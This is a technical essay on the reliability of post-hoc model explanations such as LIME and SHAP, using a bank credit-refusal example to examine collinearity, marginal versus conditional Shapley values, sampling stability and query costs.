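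Ridge's even split depends on the units, though it looks more principled. If the bank records credit limits in units half as large, the second column is always twice the first, and ridge returns coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8. Credit limit then accounts for four fifths of the score and income for one fifth. Scaling the columns first restores the even split, but that is also the analyst's choice, not something she has learned about the model.

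Lee and colleagues meet the same ambiguity in their own surrogates. They point out that all the best linear surrogates for a neighbourhood have the same values on its points. Their theorem uses the one with the smallest coefficients, and they suggest ridge regression to guarantee a single solution. That suits their purpose, which is to train a model against its surrogates and needs a stable target. It does much less for someone who wants to know which columns the model uses. Ridge gives the right answer for model B and the wrong one for A and C, with a near-perfect fit to the real applicants each time. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general situation, called underdetermination, in which no amount of data can decide between explanations and only added assumptions can break the tie. A penalty is an assumption of this kind. (Networks that output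 their own coefficients also face it, since many sets of coefficients can give the same prediction.)

The same ambiguity arises with curved models. *RetraQ* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, includes a proposition that if two smooth functions agree on a surface, their slopes along it must be equal, but their slopes perpendicular to it can differ by any amount. In our example, the surface is the line z₁ = z₂. A, B and C rise at the same rate along this line and differ only away from it.

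Real columns are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-copies cause much the same problem. If income and credit limit never differ by more than 0.02, the three models' scores for any real applicant differ by at most 0.04. An auditor who has only the bank's past applications and their scores, rounded to one decimal place, could hardly tell the models apart. The bank's analyst can tell them apart because she can submit invented applications.

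*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models trained on 24 real datasets and found that some with identical predictive behaviour had substantially different attributions, the shares of a prediction that a method assigns to each feature. Attributions mostly agreed within a model class and differed more between classes. So a bank that replaces a forest with an equally accurate model of another class may give different reasons for the same decisions.

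Retraining a model of the same class can also be enough. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no ranking of them by overall importance can at once be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Equally good models exist that rely on two collinear features in opposite orders, so a ranking that follows each model has to change when the model does. They found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

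A computer check of their proofs confirms that the theorems follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. For example, their claim that the Lasso favours one feature infinitely at any positive correlation can't hold in general, since two moderately correlated columns can both keep non-zero weights. The result also concerns rankings across retrained models, whereas the bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant. Whether that model uses her credit limit has a definite answer, which an average over 25 models that the bank never used could hide.

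### Whether inputs that never occur should count

The analyst can find that answer only by using applicants like (1, 0), and researchers disagree about whether an explanation should depend on them. Most of this debate has been about SHAP, but it applies equally to the samples used to fit a local surrogate.

SHAP's attributions are Shapley values. To compute one, imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time, in some order, and recording how much the expected output changes when each becomes known. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. The result depends on how the analyst fills in the features that are still hidden. If T is the set of revealed features, the two main choices for the expected output v(T) are

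- conditional: v(T) = E[ f(X) | X_T = x_T ], where the hidden features come from real applicants who share the revealed ones
- marginal: v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ], where they come from the whole population, whatever the revealed ones are

The conditional version uses only inputs that fit the data distribution, while the marginal version creates inputs outside it whenever features are correlated. For an applicant with z₁ = z₂ = 1, in a population where both features average zero, the conditional values are (1, 1) for all three models. The marginal values are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1), the same as the coefficients from independent samples.

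Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue that explanations should use only inputs on the data manifold, the surface on which the real data lie. They consider it an advantage that two models that behave the same on all the data get the same explanation. Otherwise a company could change the explanation without changing any real decision, by altering how its model responds to impossible inputs.

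They tested this by training a neural network on census data to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, then fine-tuning it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. A regulator who saw only the marginal values would have concluded that the second network had stopped treating men and women differently, even though nearly all of its predictions were unchanged.

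Frye and colleagues also object that training doesn't control a model's outputs far from the data, so an explanation built on those outputs may be nonsense. To show this, they generated artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector found all the outliers, and they counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and two thirds when it was highest. Conditional ones were wrong far less often. The marginal values failed because filling in features without regard to one another had itself created outliers.

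Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already argued for marginal values over conditional ones. Their example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ whose two inputs are each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the features is 0.5. Conditional values give 0.25 to each feature, although the model does not use x₂. Marginal values give 0.5 to x₁ and zero to x₂.

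Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the others unchanged. Even if this produces a strange combination, the model's response to it is part of what the model computes. On this view, Frye and colleagues' second network really had stopped using sex as an input, and the zero was correct. The network presumably inferred sex from other columns, and an auditor would have to check for that separately.

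This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about nonsense outputs. The response to a 22-year-old with thirty years in her job is part of f, but it may be weak evidence of how f treats the people who apply. Staying on the data is also difficult because the analyst needs the distribution of the hidden features given the revealed ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. An explanation of the bank's model then depends on a second model that describes the bank's applicants. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices introduce serious issues.

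In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the use. For a lender, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and set the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For a biologist, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop others that matter as much. When they used an elastic net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties, the model itself spread weight across correlated genes, so marginal values recovered more of the true genes than they had with the Lasso.

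The distinction is useful, but the tests were almost bound to come out as they did. For a linear model, the marginal value of feature j is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the feature's average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the score by exactly this amount, so the lending test favors marginal values. The outlier test of Frye and colleagues favors conditional values because it defines the correct answer by how the data arose, which conditional values are designed to reflect.

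There is still no consensus on whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal view has become dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* calls the conditional one standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to marginal values, but the choice is "not a settled matter". In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third variant the clearest. This variant draws every hidden column separately, as LIME does for tables, so its samples resemble the data least. The rating counts in its favour only if its explanations are also correct.

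For the refused applicant, the marginal side has the better case. She asked why this model refused her, and the bank shouldn't tell her that her credit limit counted if the model ignores it. A regulator who wants to know whether the decisions depend on sex, directly or through other columns, has more use for conditional values. The analyst can also fit one surrogate to realistic samples and another to independent ones. If the coefficients agree, she can ignore the dispute. They may differ only in how they divide a total among related columns, as in the example, where every pair adds up to 2. In that case, she can report the total and explain why she hasn't divided it.

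Neither version predicts what would happen if the applicant got a raise, because a raise would probably change her credit limit too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. Querying f on every possible input would not reveal how the software computes its outputs either, because different programs can compute the same function. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term "identifiability barrier" for a limit on methods that use only inputs and outputs. It describes fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair, as a structural consequence of this barrier.

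### Several correct reasons for one decision

Some kinds of explanation aren't unique even when the analyst knows everything about f. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a model's gradient and SHAP values at a given input are always unique, but that anchors (rules that keep the prediction fixed) and counterfactuals (changes that would reverse it) may not be.

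Suppose the bank refuses anyone with at least two of three warning signs: missed payments, a short time in the job and high existing debt. An applicant has all three. "You have missed payments and high debt" is a complete reason, since those two facts guarantee a refusal however long she has been in her job. Each of the other two pairs is also a complete reason. All three reasons are equally correct, and further queries could not give us grounds to prefer one.

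Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call such a set of features a local sufficient reason. If the model keeps the same prediction for every input that matches x on the set, the set is sufficient. It is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. They prove that, for some models with d yes-or-no features, one input can have on the order of

2ᵈ / √d

minimal sufficient reasons. The warning signs show how such numbers arise. If the bank had twenty of them and refused anyone with at least ten, an applicant with all twenty would have 184,756 minimal reasons, one for each way of choosing ten. This is a worst case. An applicant with exactly ten signs would have only one.

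The usual way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and try to drop them one by one. As Bassan and colleagues point out, the result depends on the order. In the three-sign example, the program drops whichever sign it tries first and reports the other two. The column order of the spreadsheet can therefore settle this explanation too, even though the program has made no error and drawn no random samples. (Finding the smallest reason can also be very hard computationally.)

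A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the prediction for every input, not only for x. Bassan and colleagues prove that each model has exactly one minimal set of this kind. Suppose that A and B are both global sufficient reasons, and that inputs x and z agree on every feature that A and B share. A third input that copies x on the features in A and z on all the others matches x on A, so the model gives it the same prediction as x. It also matches z on B, so it has the same prediction as z. The predictions for x and z are therefore equal, so the shared features are sufficient by themselves. Two different minimal sets can't both exist, because the features they share would form a smaller sufficient set.

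The third input in this argument may never occur. Bassan and colleagues allow every combination of feature values, and without that assumption the proof fails. Suppose income always equals credit limit and only real applicants count. Then income alone and credit limit alone can each be a minimal global reason for a model that uses only income, and these two reasons have no feature in common. The uniqueness result therefore depends on accepting inputs that don't occur in the data, which Frye and colleagues oppose.

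Bassan and colleagues show that the unique global reason consists of every feature that can change the prediction for at least one input when changed alone. For the three-sign rule this is all three signs, and for a forest trained on twenty columns it is probably most of the twenty. The applicant learns which parts of her application the model ever uses, but not why it refused her.

As a compromise, the analyst could report only the features that appear in every minimal reason for a case, but some cases have no such features. Bassan and colleagues call these features necessary, and they show that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone could reverse the prediction. An applicant with two of the three signs has two necessary features, but an applicant with all three has none, because removing any one sign still leaves two. For her, the analyst could report all three pairs, state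 the rule ("any two of these three"), or choose the reason whose features she can most easily change. The last option may be the most helpful, as long as the analyst tells her that other reasons exist.

Even when a method gives a unique explanation, many different models can share it. Günther and colleagues take all the models that give the same prediction as f at x, then keep only those with the same explanation there. They call the explanation informative if this narrower set is less complex than the original one, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general. Each rules out some models, but those that remain can behave in just as many ways away from x.

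The standard is demanding because it measures what an explanation reveals about the whole model, while the applicant asked about one decision. But the proposed remedies are useful to the analyst. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP values do if the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around x. Coefficients alone carry no such guarantee, so the analyst should at least state the region in which she fitted them and the largest error she found on fresh samples from it.

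## Telling sampling noise from real ambiguity

Suppose the bank's analyst explains the same refusal twice and gets a coefficient of −0.08 for income in one run and −0.03 in the other. She has probably drawn too few samples. But two runs can also agree to the third decimal on a meaningless coefficient, because its value came from the fitting procedure and not from the samples. She can tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time.

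| Check | If the coefficient changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new random seeds | Sampling noise, or two features so close that their order flips | The result is repeatable, perhaps for a bad reason |
| Increase n | Noise, if the spread between runs halves when n quadruples | Too few samples wasn't the problem |
| Vary ν | The answer depends on the neighbourhood | The model is nearly linear there, or every width tried was too large |
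| Drop or change the penalty | The penalty was deciding the answer | The samples probably determine it |
| Move x slightly, with the same seeds | The model changes there, or x has crossed the edge of a bin | The explanation also holds for near-copies of x |

The order matters because if she changes the width ν while the coefficients still vary between runs, she can't tell whether the new width or sampling noise changed them.

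The earlier example with f(z) = z₁², ten standard normal columns and x = (2, 0, ..., 0) shows the difference between sampling noise and dependence on ν. Without bins or a penalty, the fitted slopes for the first column are as follows, with approximate standard deviations over reruns.

| Samples | Slope at ν = 2.37 (default) | Slope at ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 2.00 ± 0.03 |

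Extra samples make each slope more precise but don't bring the two any closer together. Each is the right answer for its own neighbourhood.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) prove in *What does LIME really see in images?* that the coefficients converge as the number of samples n grows if the surrogate has no penalty. The n in their theorem grows with d⁷ and e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. They call its control over the error quite poor when there are many patches or the kernel is narrow. At ν = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, and LIME may well need far fewer.

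Reruns can be reassuring even when the explanation is wrong. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built artificial data with eight features. A tree split the data into six regions using the first three features, and three features determined the label within each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions and often missed the ones that determined the label within them. In one region, LIME found the correct three features when the sampler's standard deviation was reduced to a tenth, but more reruns at the original setting would not have found them.

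Zhang and colleagues also judged that LIME's explanations of a model trained on the Compas data were trustworthy, partly because the same features came up for two different defendants. This is weak evidence, since a surrogate that isn't local at all would also give the same features for both.

### How many samples count

The effective sample size, which was about 7 at ν = 0.5 in the earlier example, is

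n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of a sample. If 100 samples have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, n_eff is 100. If all the weights are equal, it is n.

For standard normal data, the analyst can calculate it before making any queries. In one column where the input has the value x, the averages are

- average of w = ν/√(1 + ν²) · exp(−x² / 2(1 + ν²))
- average of w² = ν/√(2 + ν²) · exp(−x² / (2 + ν²))

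Squaring the first, dividing by the second and multiplying over d independent columns gives

n_eff ≈ n · [ν√(2 + ν²) / (1 + ν²)]ᵈ · exp(−‖x‖² / ((1 + ν²)(2 + ν²)))

The factor in square brackets is the loss from each column, and the last factor is the loss from x being far from the centre of the data. For n = 5,000, d = 10 and x = (2, 0, ..., 0), the results are:

| ν | Factor for ten columns | Factor for the position of x | n_eff |
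|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 | 0.89 | 0.92 | about 4,100 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.51 | about 610 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.24 | about 7 |

At ν = 0.5, n_eff is less than the surrogate's number of coefficients, 11, and raising it back to 610 would take about 420,000 queries. n_eff is lower for unusual applicants than for typical ones. At the same width, it would be 30 for an applicant exactly average in every column and about 1 for an applicant three standard deviations from average in one column.

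A large n_eff doesn't rule out ambiguity, because it is no help with columns that are equal in every sample.

### When the penalty supplies the answer

One formula covers both a shortage of weight and a duplicated column. Take some direction in which the coefficients could change, such as more weight on income and less on credit limit. Let λ be the weighted variation of the samples along it, formally an eigenvalue of XᵀWX, where the rows of X are the centred samples and W holds their weights. If the ridge penalty has the constant α, it multiplies the least-squares answer in that direction by

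λ / (λ + α)

With LIME's default α of 1, the factor for the first column of the example is 0.999 at the default width but only about 0.06 at ν = 0.5, so the penalty removed most of the slope at the smaller width. For two equal columns, λ is zero in the direction that shifts weight from one to the other. The penalty then fixes the difference between their coefficients at zero in every run, for every n and ν, which makes a coefficient look perfectly stable even though the samples can't determine it.

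Tan and colleagues attribute much of LIME's instability on images to the tiny weights its samples receive. They assume Euclidean distance between the binary strings and a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as the default for images. With 20 patches, a sample missing one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a typical sample, missing half of them, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only one sample in 50,000 is missing fewer than two patches. The regularization penalty therefore dominates the loss, the coefficients shrink almost to zero, and noise determines their order.

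Stability was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. For one image, the index was below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples.

Whether this happens to someone running the released code depends on the distance function. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance, citing Ribeiro and colleagues' advice for images, but the image code seems to use cosine distance by default. With cosine distance and the same width, an image missing half its patches has a weight of 0.25, and one missing a single patch has a weight of 0.99. The effective size of 5,000 samples would then be about 3,600, whereas with Euclidean distance a single sample can carry nearly all the weight. Anyone applying their diagnosis to other explanations should first check which distance was used.

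For images, the version with the weights built into the sampler keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)), which is 0.9999999 at ν = 0.25. If the experiment followed the formula, practically every sample at that width was the original image, so the surrogate had nothing to learn from and ridge regression would give every patch the same coefficient each time. That would explain why the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was 0.998 with 1,024 samples. At ν = 5, where the sampler does remove patches, the index was only 0.661.

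Tan and colleagues also removed one component of LIME at a time. At small widths, removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable, while removing the penalty helped only slightly. They explain that when the weights are close to zero, the regression has too few independent samples to give a stable answer, even by least squares. So dropping the penalty is a useful check, but it won't stabilize a surrogate with an n_eff of 7.

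Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue for dropping the ridge penalty because the outputs of a black box contain no noise. But even without noise, duplicated columns allow many equally good solutions. Dropping the penalty may not reveal them, because much regression software returns the one with the smallest coefficients, as a tiny ridge penalty would.

Changing the units of one column is a better test, provided the analyst does it after the program's own scaling. If the samples determine both coefficients, halving the unit of credit limit halves its coefficient and does not change the income coefficient. With the duplicated columns from the earlier example, the income coefficient falls from 1 to 0.4.

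A sampler can also leave a coefficient undetermined by never changing a feature. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of LIME that works without training data. It draws each numeric value from a normal distribution centered on the applicant's own value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value. If she has no missed payments, the standard deviation is zero, so every sample has no missed payments either. As described, the method could never detect that missed payments matter to the model, and every run would fail in the same way.

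### Indices of stability

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures. To compute them, the analyst runs LIME several times with the same settings, keeping p features each time, and compares every pair of runs.

- The variables stability index (VSI) is the average over pairs of the number of shared features divided by p.
- The coefficients stability index (CSI) uses a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it takes the share of pairs whose intervals overlap, and then averages over the features.

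Both indices run from 0 to 100. If LIME picked 7 of 20 features at random, the VSI would average 35, so a score of 40 is only slightly better than chance.

Visani and colleagues tried the indices on loan data from several Italian financial institutions, using a boosted decision tree model and ten runs per setting. One choice of kernel width and penalty gave high values on both indices, while a bad choice gave explanations that differed from run to run. The stable explanation for one good payer relied mainly on a credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. They point out that this makes financial sense, but that a stable explanation may still approximate the model poorly.

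The CSI is a poor measure of a coefficient's precision. If the intervals have the correct width, intervals from two runs overlap about 99% of the time, however wide they are. A coefficient of 0.1 ± 5 would score as well as one of 0.1 ± 0.001. A low CSI therefore mostly means that the intervals are too narrow. Visani and colleagues' formula makes them too narrow when the kernel is narrow, because it in effect counts all n samples instead of n_eff. If the misfit is about equally large everywhere, the intervals at ν = 1 in the example above would be about √(610/5,000) ≈ 0.35 times the correct width.

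A low CSI is still a useful warning, but a high one is less informative. The index can't detect when the penalty has fixed a coefficient, because neither the coefficient nor its interval changes between runs. It seems simpler to report each coefficient with its standard deviation over the runs, alongside n_eff.

### Choosing n by a test and ν by a target

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide how many samples are enough. (Their S stands for "stabilized", unlike the "smoothed" one of Gaudel and colleagues.) LIME's Lasso step adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the two highest correlations at some step. The program accepts the leader only if

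ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α · √(2s²/n)

where s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk. The 2 is there because a second run, which the leader also has to win, would have noise of its own. If the test fails, the program starts again with

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z)²

samples, where Z is the value that the current gap reaches. If the gap reaches 0.8 with 1,000 samples, the program needs about 4,200. Half the gap would take four times as many, and an exact tie would take infinitely many, so the user sets a cap.

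It helps the analyst to know when the program hits the cap, because this suggests that two features matter about equally and she can report them as tied. Both coefficients may still be known quite precisely, unlike the coefficients of duplicated columns, where only the sum is known.

On a random forest for breast cancer data, LIME with 1,000 samples averaged a Jaccard index of 0.61 for the top feature and 0.59 for the top five. S-LIME, with a cap of 10,000 samples, scored 1.0 for each of the first four positions and 0.85 for the top five, where two features had nearly the same effect. On a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, LIME scored between 0.17 and 0.37 and S-LIME between 0.78 and 1.0. However, LIME used 1,000 samples throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000 on the sepsis model. The comparison therefore shows that more samples help and that the test can estimate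 roughly how many are needed, but not that S-LIME beats LIME when both use the same number.

A wrong explanation can also have a perfect Jaccard index. In a test with a known function, Zhou and colleagues expected x₁ to come before x₂, and S-LIME's choices agreed across all runs. But x₂ should come first locally, because the slopes of the relevant term, 10 sin(πx₁x₂), at their test point (x₁ = 0.51, x₂ = 0.49) are about 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂. The index would be 1 for either order because it compares runs only with each other.

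OptiLIME chooses the kernel width instead. The user sets a minimum R², say 0.9, and the program looks for the largest width that reaches it. In an example with one feature, Visani and colleagues found that R² fell and the CSI rose as the width grew, so the largest acceptable width was also the most stable one. To find it, they fold the R² curve over at the target T:

ℓ(ν) = R²(ν) if R²(ν) ≤ T, and 2T − R²(ν) otherwise

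This function peaks where R² equals the target. Bayesian optimisation then searches for the peak, using the results so far to pick the next width. In the example, it started with 20 random widths and refined the search 40 times.

They also explained a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on medical records with 79 features, with a target of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. A local explanation should show this kind of difference.

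Zhou and colleagues correctly object that OptiLIME doesn't make LIME more stable at any given width. A bigger worry is that R² doesn't always fall as the width grows. If a score rises steadily with income but has small ripples, a straight line fits well over a tiny or very wide range but badly in between. OptiLIME would choose the wide range and return the global trend.

Kopper's rule instead sets a lower limit on the width, the smallest at which the coefficients are stable. If that width is smaller than OptiLIME's, the widths in between should give both a stable surrogate and a good fit, as long as R² falls steadily as the width grows. If it is larger, no width gives both at the current sample size n, and the analyst needs more samples or a different kind of surrogate.

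### What the intervals cover

*BayLIME* (2020) adds prior knowledge about the coefficients, and reports more consistent explanations, less dependence on kernel settings and better fidelity. In Bayesian regression with a normal prior, the estimate of a single coefficient is an average,

β = (p₀ · β₀ + p · b) / (p₀ + p)

where β₀ is the prior value, b is the least-squares value, and p₀ and p measure how much information the prior and the samples contain. Ridge regression is the special case with β₀ = 0. The prior stays the same when the analyst draws new samples or changes ν, so explanations become more consistent the more the prior counts. This is an improvement if the prior is right. If it is wrong, she gets the same mistake more reliably.

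BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), gives each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability such as 95%. It also uses this uncertainty to estimate how many samples to draw and which ones would narrow the intervals fastest. An interval is more useful to the bank than the coefficient alone, because the analyst can see from a single run whether the sign is in doubt.

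But an interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty from sampling one neighbourhood finitely many times. In the example with 5,000 samples, 95% intervals for the slope would run from about 0.52 to 0.68 at the default width and from 1.87 to 2.13 at ν = 1. These intervals don't overlap, though each would be correct for its own width. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of sampler, features and surrogate.

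When columns are duplicated, the samples contain no information about how to divide the weight between them. The interval for the difference between their weights is therefore as wide as the prior allows, and a wide prior will reveal the ambiguity. However, in some Bayesian regressions the width of the prior is proportional to the misfit, so a surrogate that fits perfectly gets a narrow interval even though the samples don't determine the split.

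### Nearly identical inputs

The last check is to move x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure how much an explanation can change for a small change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of coefficients for x, and ε was 0.1 in their experiments. For categorical data, where small steps make little sense, they take the maximum over rows of the test set within ε of x. They don't give an ideal value for L and use it only to compare methods.

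On handwritten digits, LIME was the most sensitive of the methods tested. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, were generally less stable than those that use the model's gradients. But the gradient methods also produced very different maps for two photographs of a dog that look the same to a person, even though the model gave the breed almost the same probability in each (0.7308 and 0.7307).

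For LIME, L mixes the effect of moving x with sampling noise. If the slope has a standard deviation of 0.04 across reruns, two runs typically differ by about 0.06. For inputs 0.001 apart, this noise alone gives a ratio of about 60, even if the model's own slope changes by only 2 per unit. A search for the largest ratio will tend to pick out such pairs. Using the same seeds for x and x′ removes most of this noise, and the analyst should do this before concluding that an explanation is fragile.

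A low L isn't necessarily good either. In the example, the true slope 2x₁ changes by 2 per unit, but at LIME's default width the fitted slope changes by only 0.30, because the wide kernel averages over most of the data.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable where the model itself isn't. They think it should include the model's quirks if the purpose is debugging, but not if the purpose is to understand what the model has learned about the world. The refused applicant's case is closer to debugging. If a few pounds of extra income really would change how the model treats her, she should know. The analyst can check this by querying the model at a few points between x and x′.

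### Explanations that never vary

A deterministic method such as DLIME always passes the rerun check, with a VSI of 100. But fixing the random seed also makes ordinary LIME deterministic, without making its coefficients any better determined. If income and credit limit are equal in the training rows that DLIME uses, it has no more basis for dividing the weight between them than LIME does. The analyst can bring back the hidden variation by drawing random subsets of the training data and explaining x with each.

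Using a fixed set of real rows also risks overfitting, because a surrogate may fit the few rows near x very well and still be wrong about a new applicant similar to x. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) studies methods such as MAPLE, which reuse one finite dataset for every explanation. LIME, by contrast, can draw fresh samples from its neighbourhood for as long as the bank will pay for queries, so the analyst can test the surrogate on new samples.

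They measure the error at a real row by taking the surrogates fitted at points near it and comparing their predictions with the model's output there. For m rows, they prove that, with high probability and up to constants,

error on new rows ≤ error on the fitted rows + ρ · R · ln m

R measures how flexible a single surrogate is, and for simple models it typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide. If none of them overlap, it is √m, so ρ · R doesn't shrink as the data grow and the theorem guarantees nothing. Narrow neighbourhoods are therefore risky even when the fit looks excellent.

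In experiments with neural networks on several regression datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only like m^0.2 without a sharp rise in the error. For a bank with 30,000 past applications, ρ/√m would then be about 0.05. They also fitted surrogates to one half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half. The gap between the two errors mostly shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. The error on the fitted half always rose with the width, but the error on the other half fell over part of the range. An analyst who looked only at the fitted half would therefore have picked too narrow a neighbourhood.

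The bank can run the same test by keeping half of its past applications out of the fit. The applications used for the surrogates should be ones that the model wasn't trained on, because the theorem assumes this. Both the theorem and the test concern the average over all applicants, so an unusual applicant could still get a bad surrogate.

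## What one explanation costs

The reruns, fresh samples and held-out tests of the previous section all take model queries, and the bank may have to pay for each one. For a surrogate fitted to samples, the time for one explanation is roughly

time ≈ n · t + c · n · d²

where t is the time for one query and c is the time for one arithmetic operation, about a billionth of a second on an ordinary computer. The first term covers the queries. The second covers the least-squares fit, which multiplies every pair of columns in every sample.

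With 5,000 samples and ten features, the fit takes about 500,000 operations, or half a millisecond. The queries take 5 seconds if the model needs a millisecond for each, and 2.8 hours if it needs two seconds and answers one at a time. Both times are proportional to n, so drawing more samples doesn't change which is larger. The fit takes longer than the queries only when c · d² exceeds t, which requires more than about 1,000 features for the fast model and 45,000 for the slow one.

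Knab and colleagues also count the time taken to generate the samples. That time is negligible for tabular data, but a sampler that rewrites sentences or fills gaps in images runs its own neural network for every sample.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop, or under 0.6 milliseconds per query. Explaining one prediction from Inception, an image network, took around 10 minutes, or about 0.12 seconds per query if that also used 5,000 samples. These timings depend heavily on the hardware, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

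The analyst can draw all the samples before querying the model, so she can send them in parallel. Sending fifty at a time would cut the 2.8 hours to a little over three minutes, but at a penny per query each explanation would still cost £50. Explaining all 30,000 past applications separately would take 150 million queries, or about 42 hours at a millisecond each.

For tabular data, the bank can avoid much of this computation. LIME's default sampler draws from the whole dataset regardless of which applicant is being explained, so the bank could query the model on 5,000 samples once and reweight them for every applicant. Changing the kernel width, the penalty or the number of features shown also requires only a new fit. OptiLIME's 60 trial widths need no extra queries if the program keeps its samples. Samplers centred on x give better locality but require more queries per applicant, even when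 n stays the same, because samples drawn close to one applicant are of little use for another.

LIME shows only K features, and finding the K that fit best can take a lot of computation because it means comparing every possible set of K. Ribeiro and colleagues call this intractable and use the Lasso as an approximation. The bank can do the full search, because its twenty columns contain only 15,504 sets of five, and an ordinary computer can fit them all quickly without extra queries. A text with 1,000 different words contains about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten, so there the analyst needs the approximation.

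### When each query depends on the last

Some explanations require a search in which each query depends on the previous answer. For example, to find where the decision changes between the refused applicant and an approved one, a program can query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth of the distance between the two applicants. This search needs few queries, but they can't run in parallel. If each query takes two seconds, a search with 1,000 dependent steps takes 33 minutes, however many machines the bank rents.

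Searching for an anchor, a rule that keeps the prediction fixed, takes more computation because there are so many candidate rules. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 20 rules with one condition, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. Testing each of these 1,350 rules on its own 1,000 samples requires 1.35 million queries, which take 22 minutes with the fast model and a month with the slow one.

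A program can reduce the number of rules it tests to at most 205 by keeping only the best five rules of each size and adding one condition to each. However, it may drop two conditions that are useless separately but decisive together. For short rules, it is safer to test every rule on the same set of samples. If each feature independently keeps the applicant's value in half the samples, any three features all keep it in an eighth of them, so 8,000 queries give every three-condition rule about 1,000 relevant samples. A ten-condition rule would get only about eight, which is too few to test it reliably.

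A genetic algorithm scores a population of altered applications, then creates the next population by combining and altering the best ones. Ten generations of 1,000 applications require 10,000 queries. The program can run the queries within a generation in parallel, but it must run the generations one after another.

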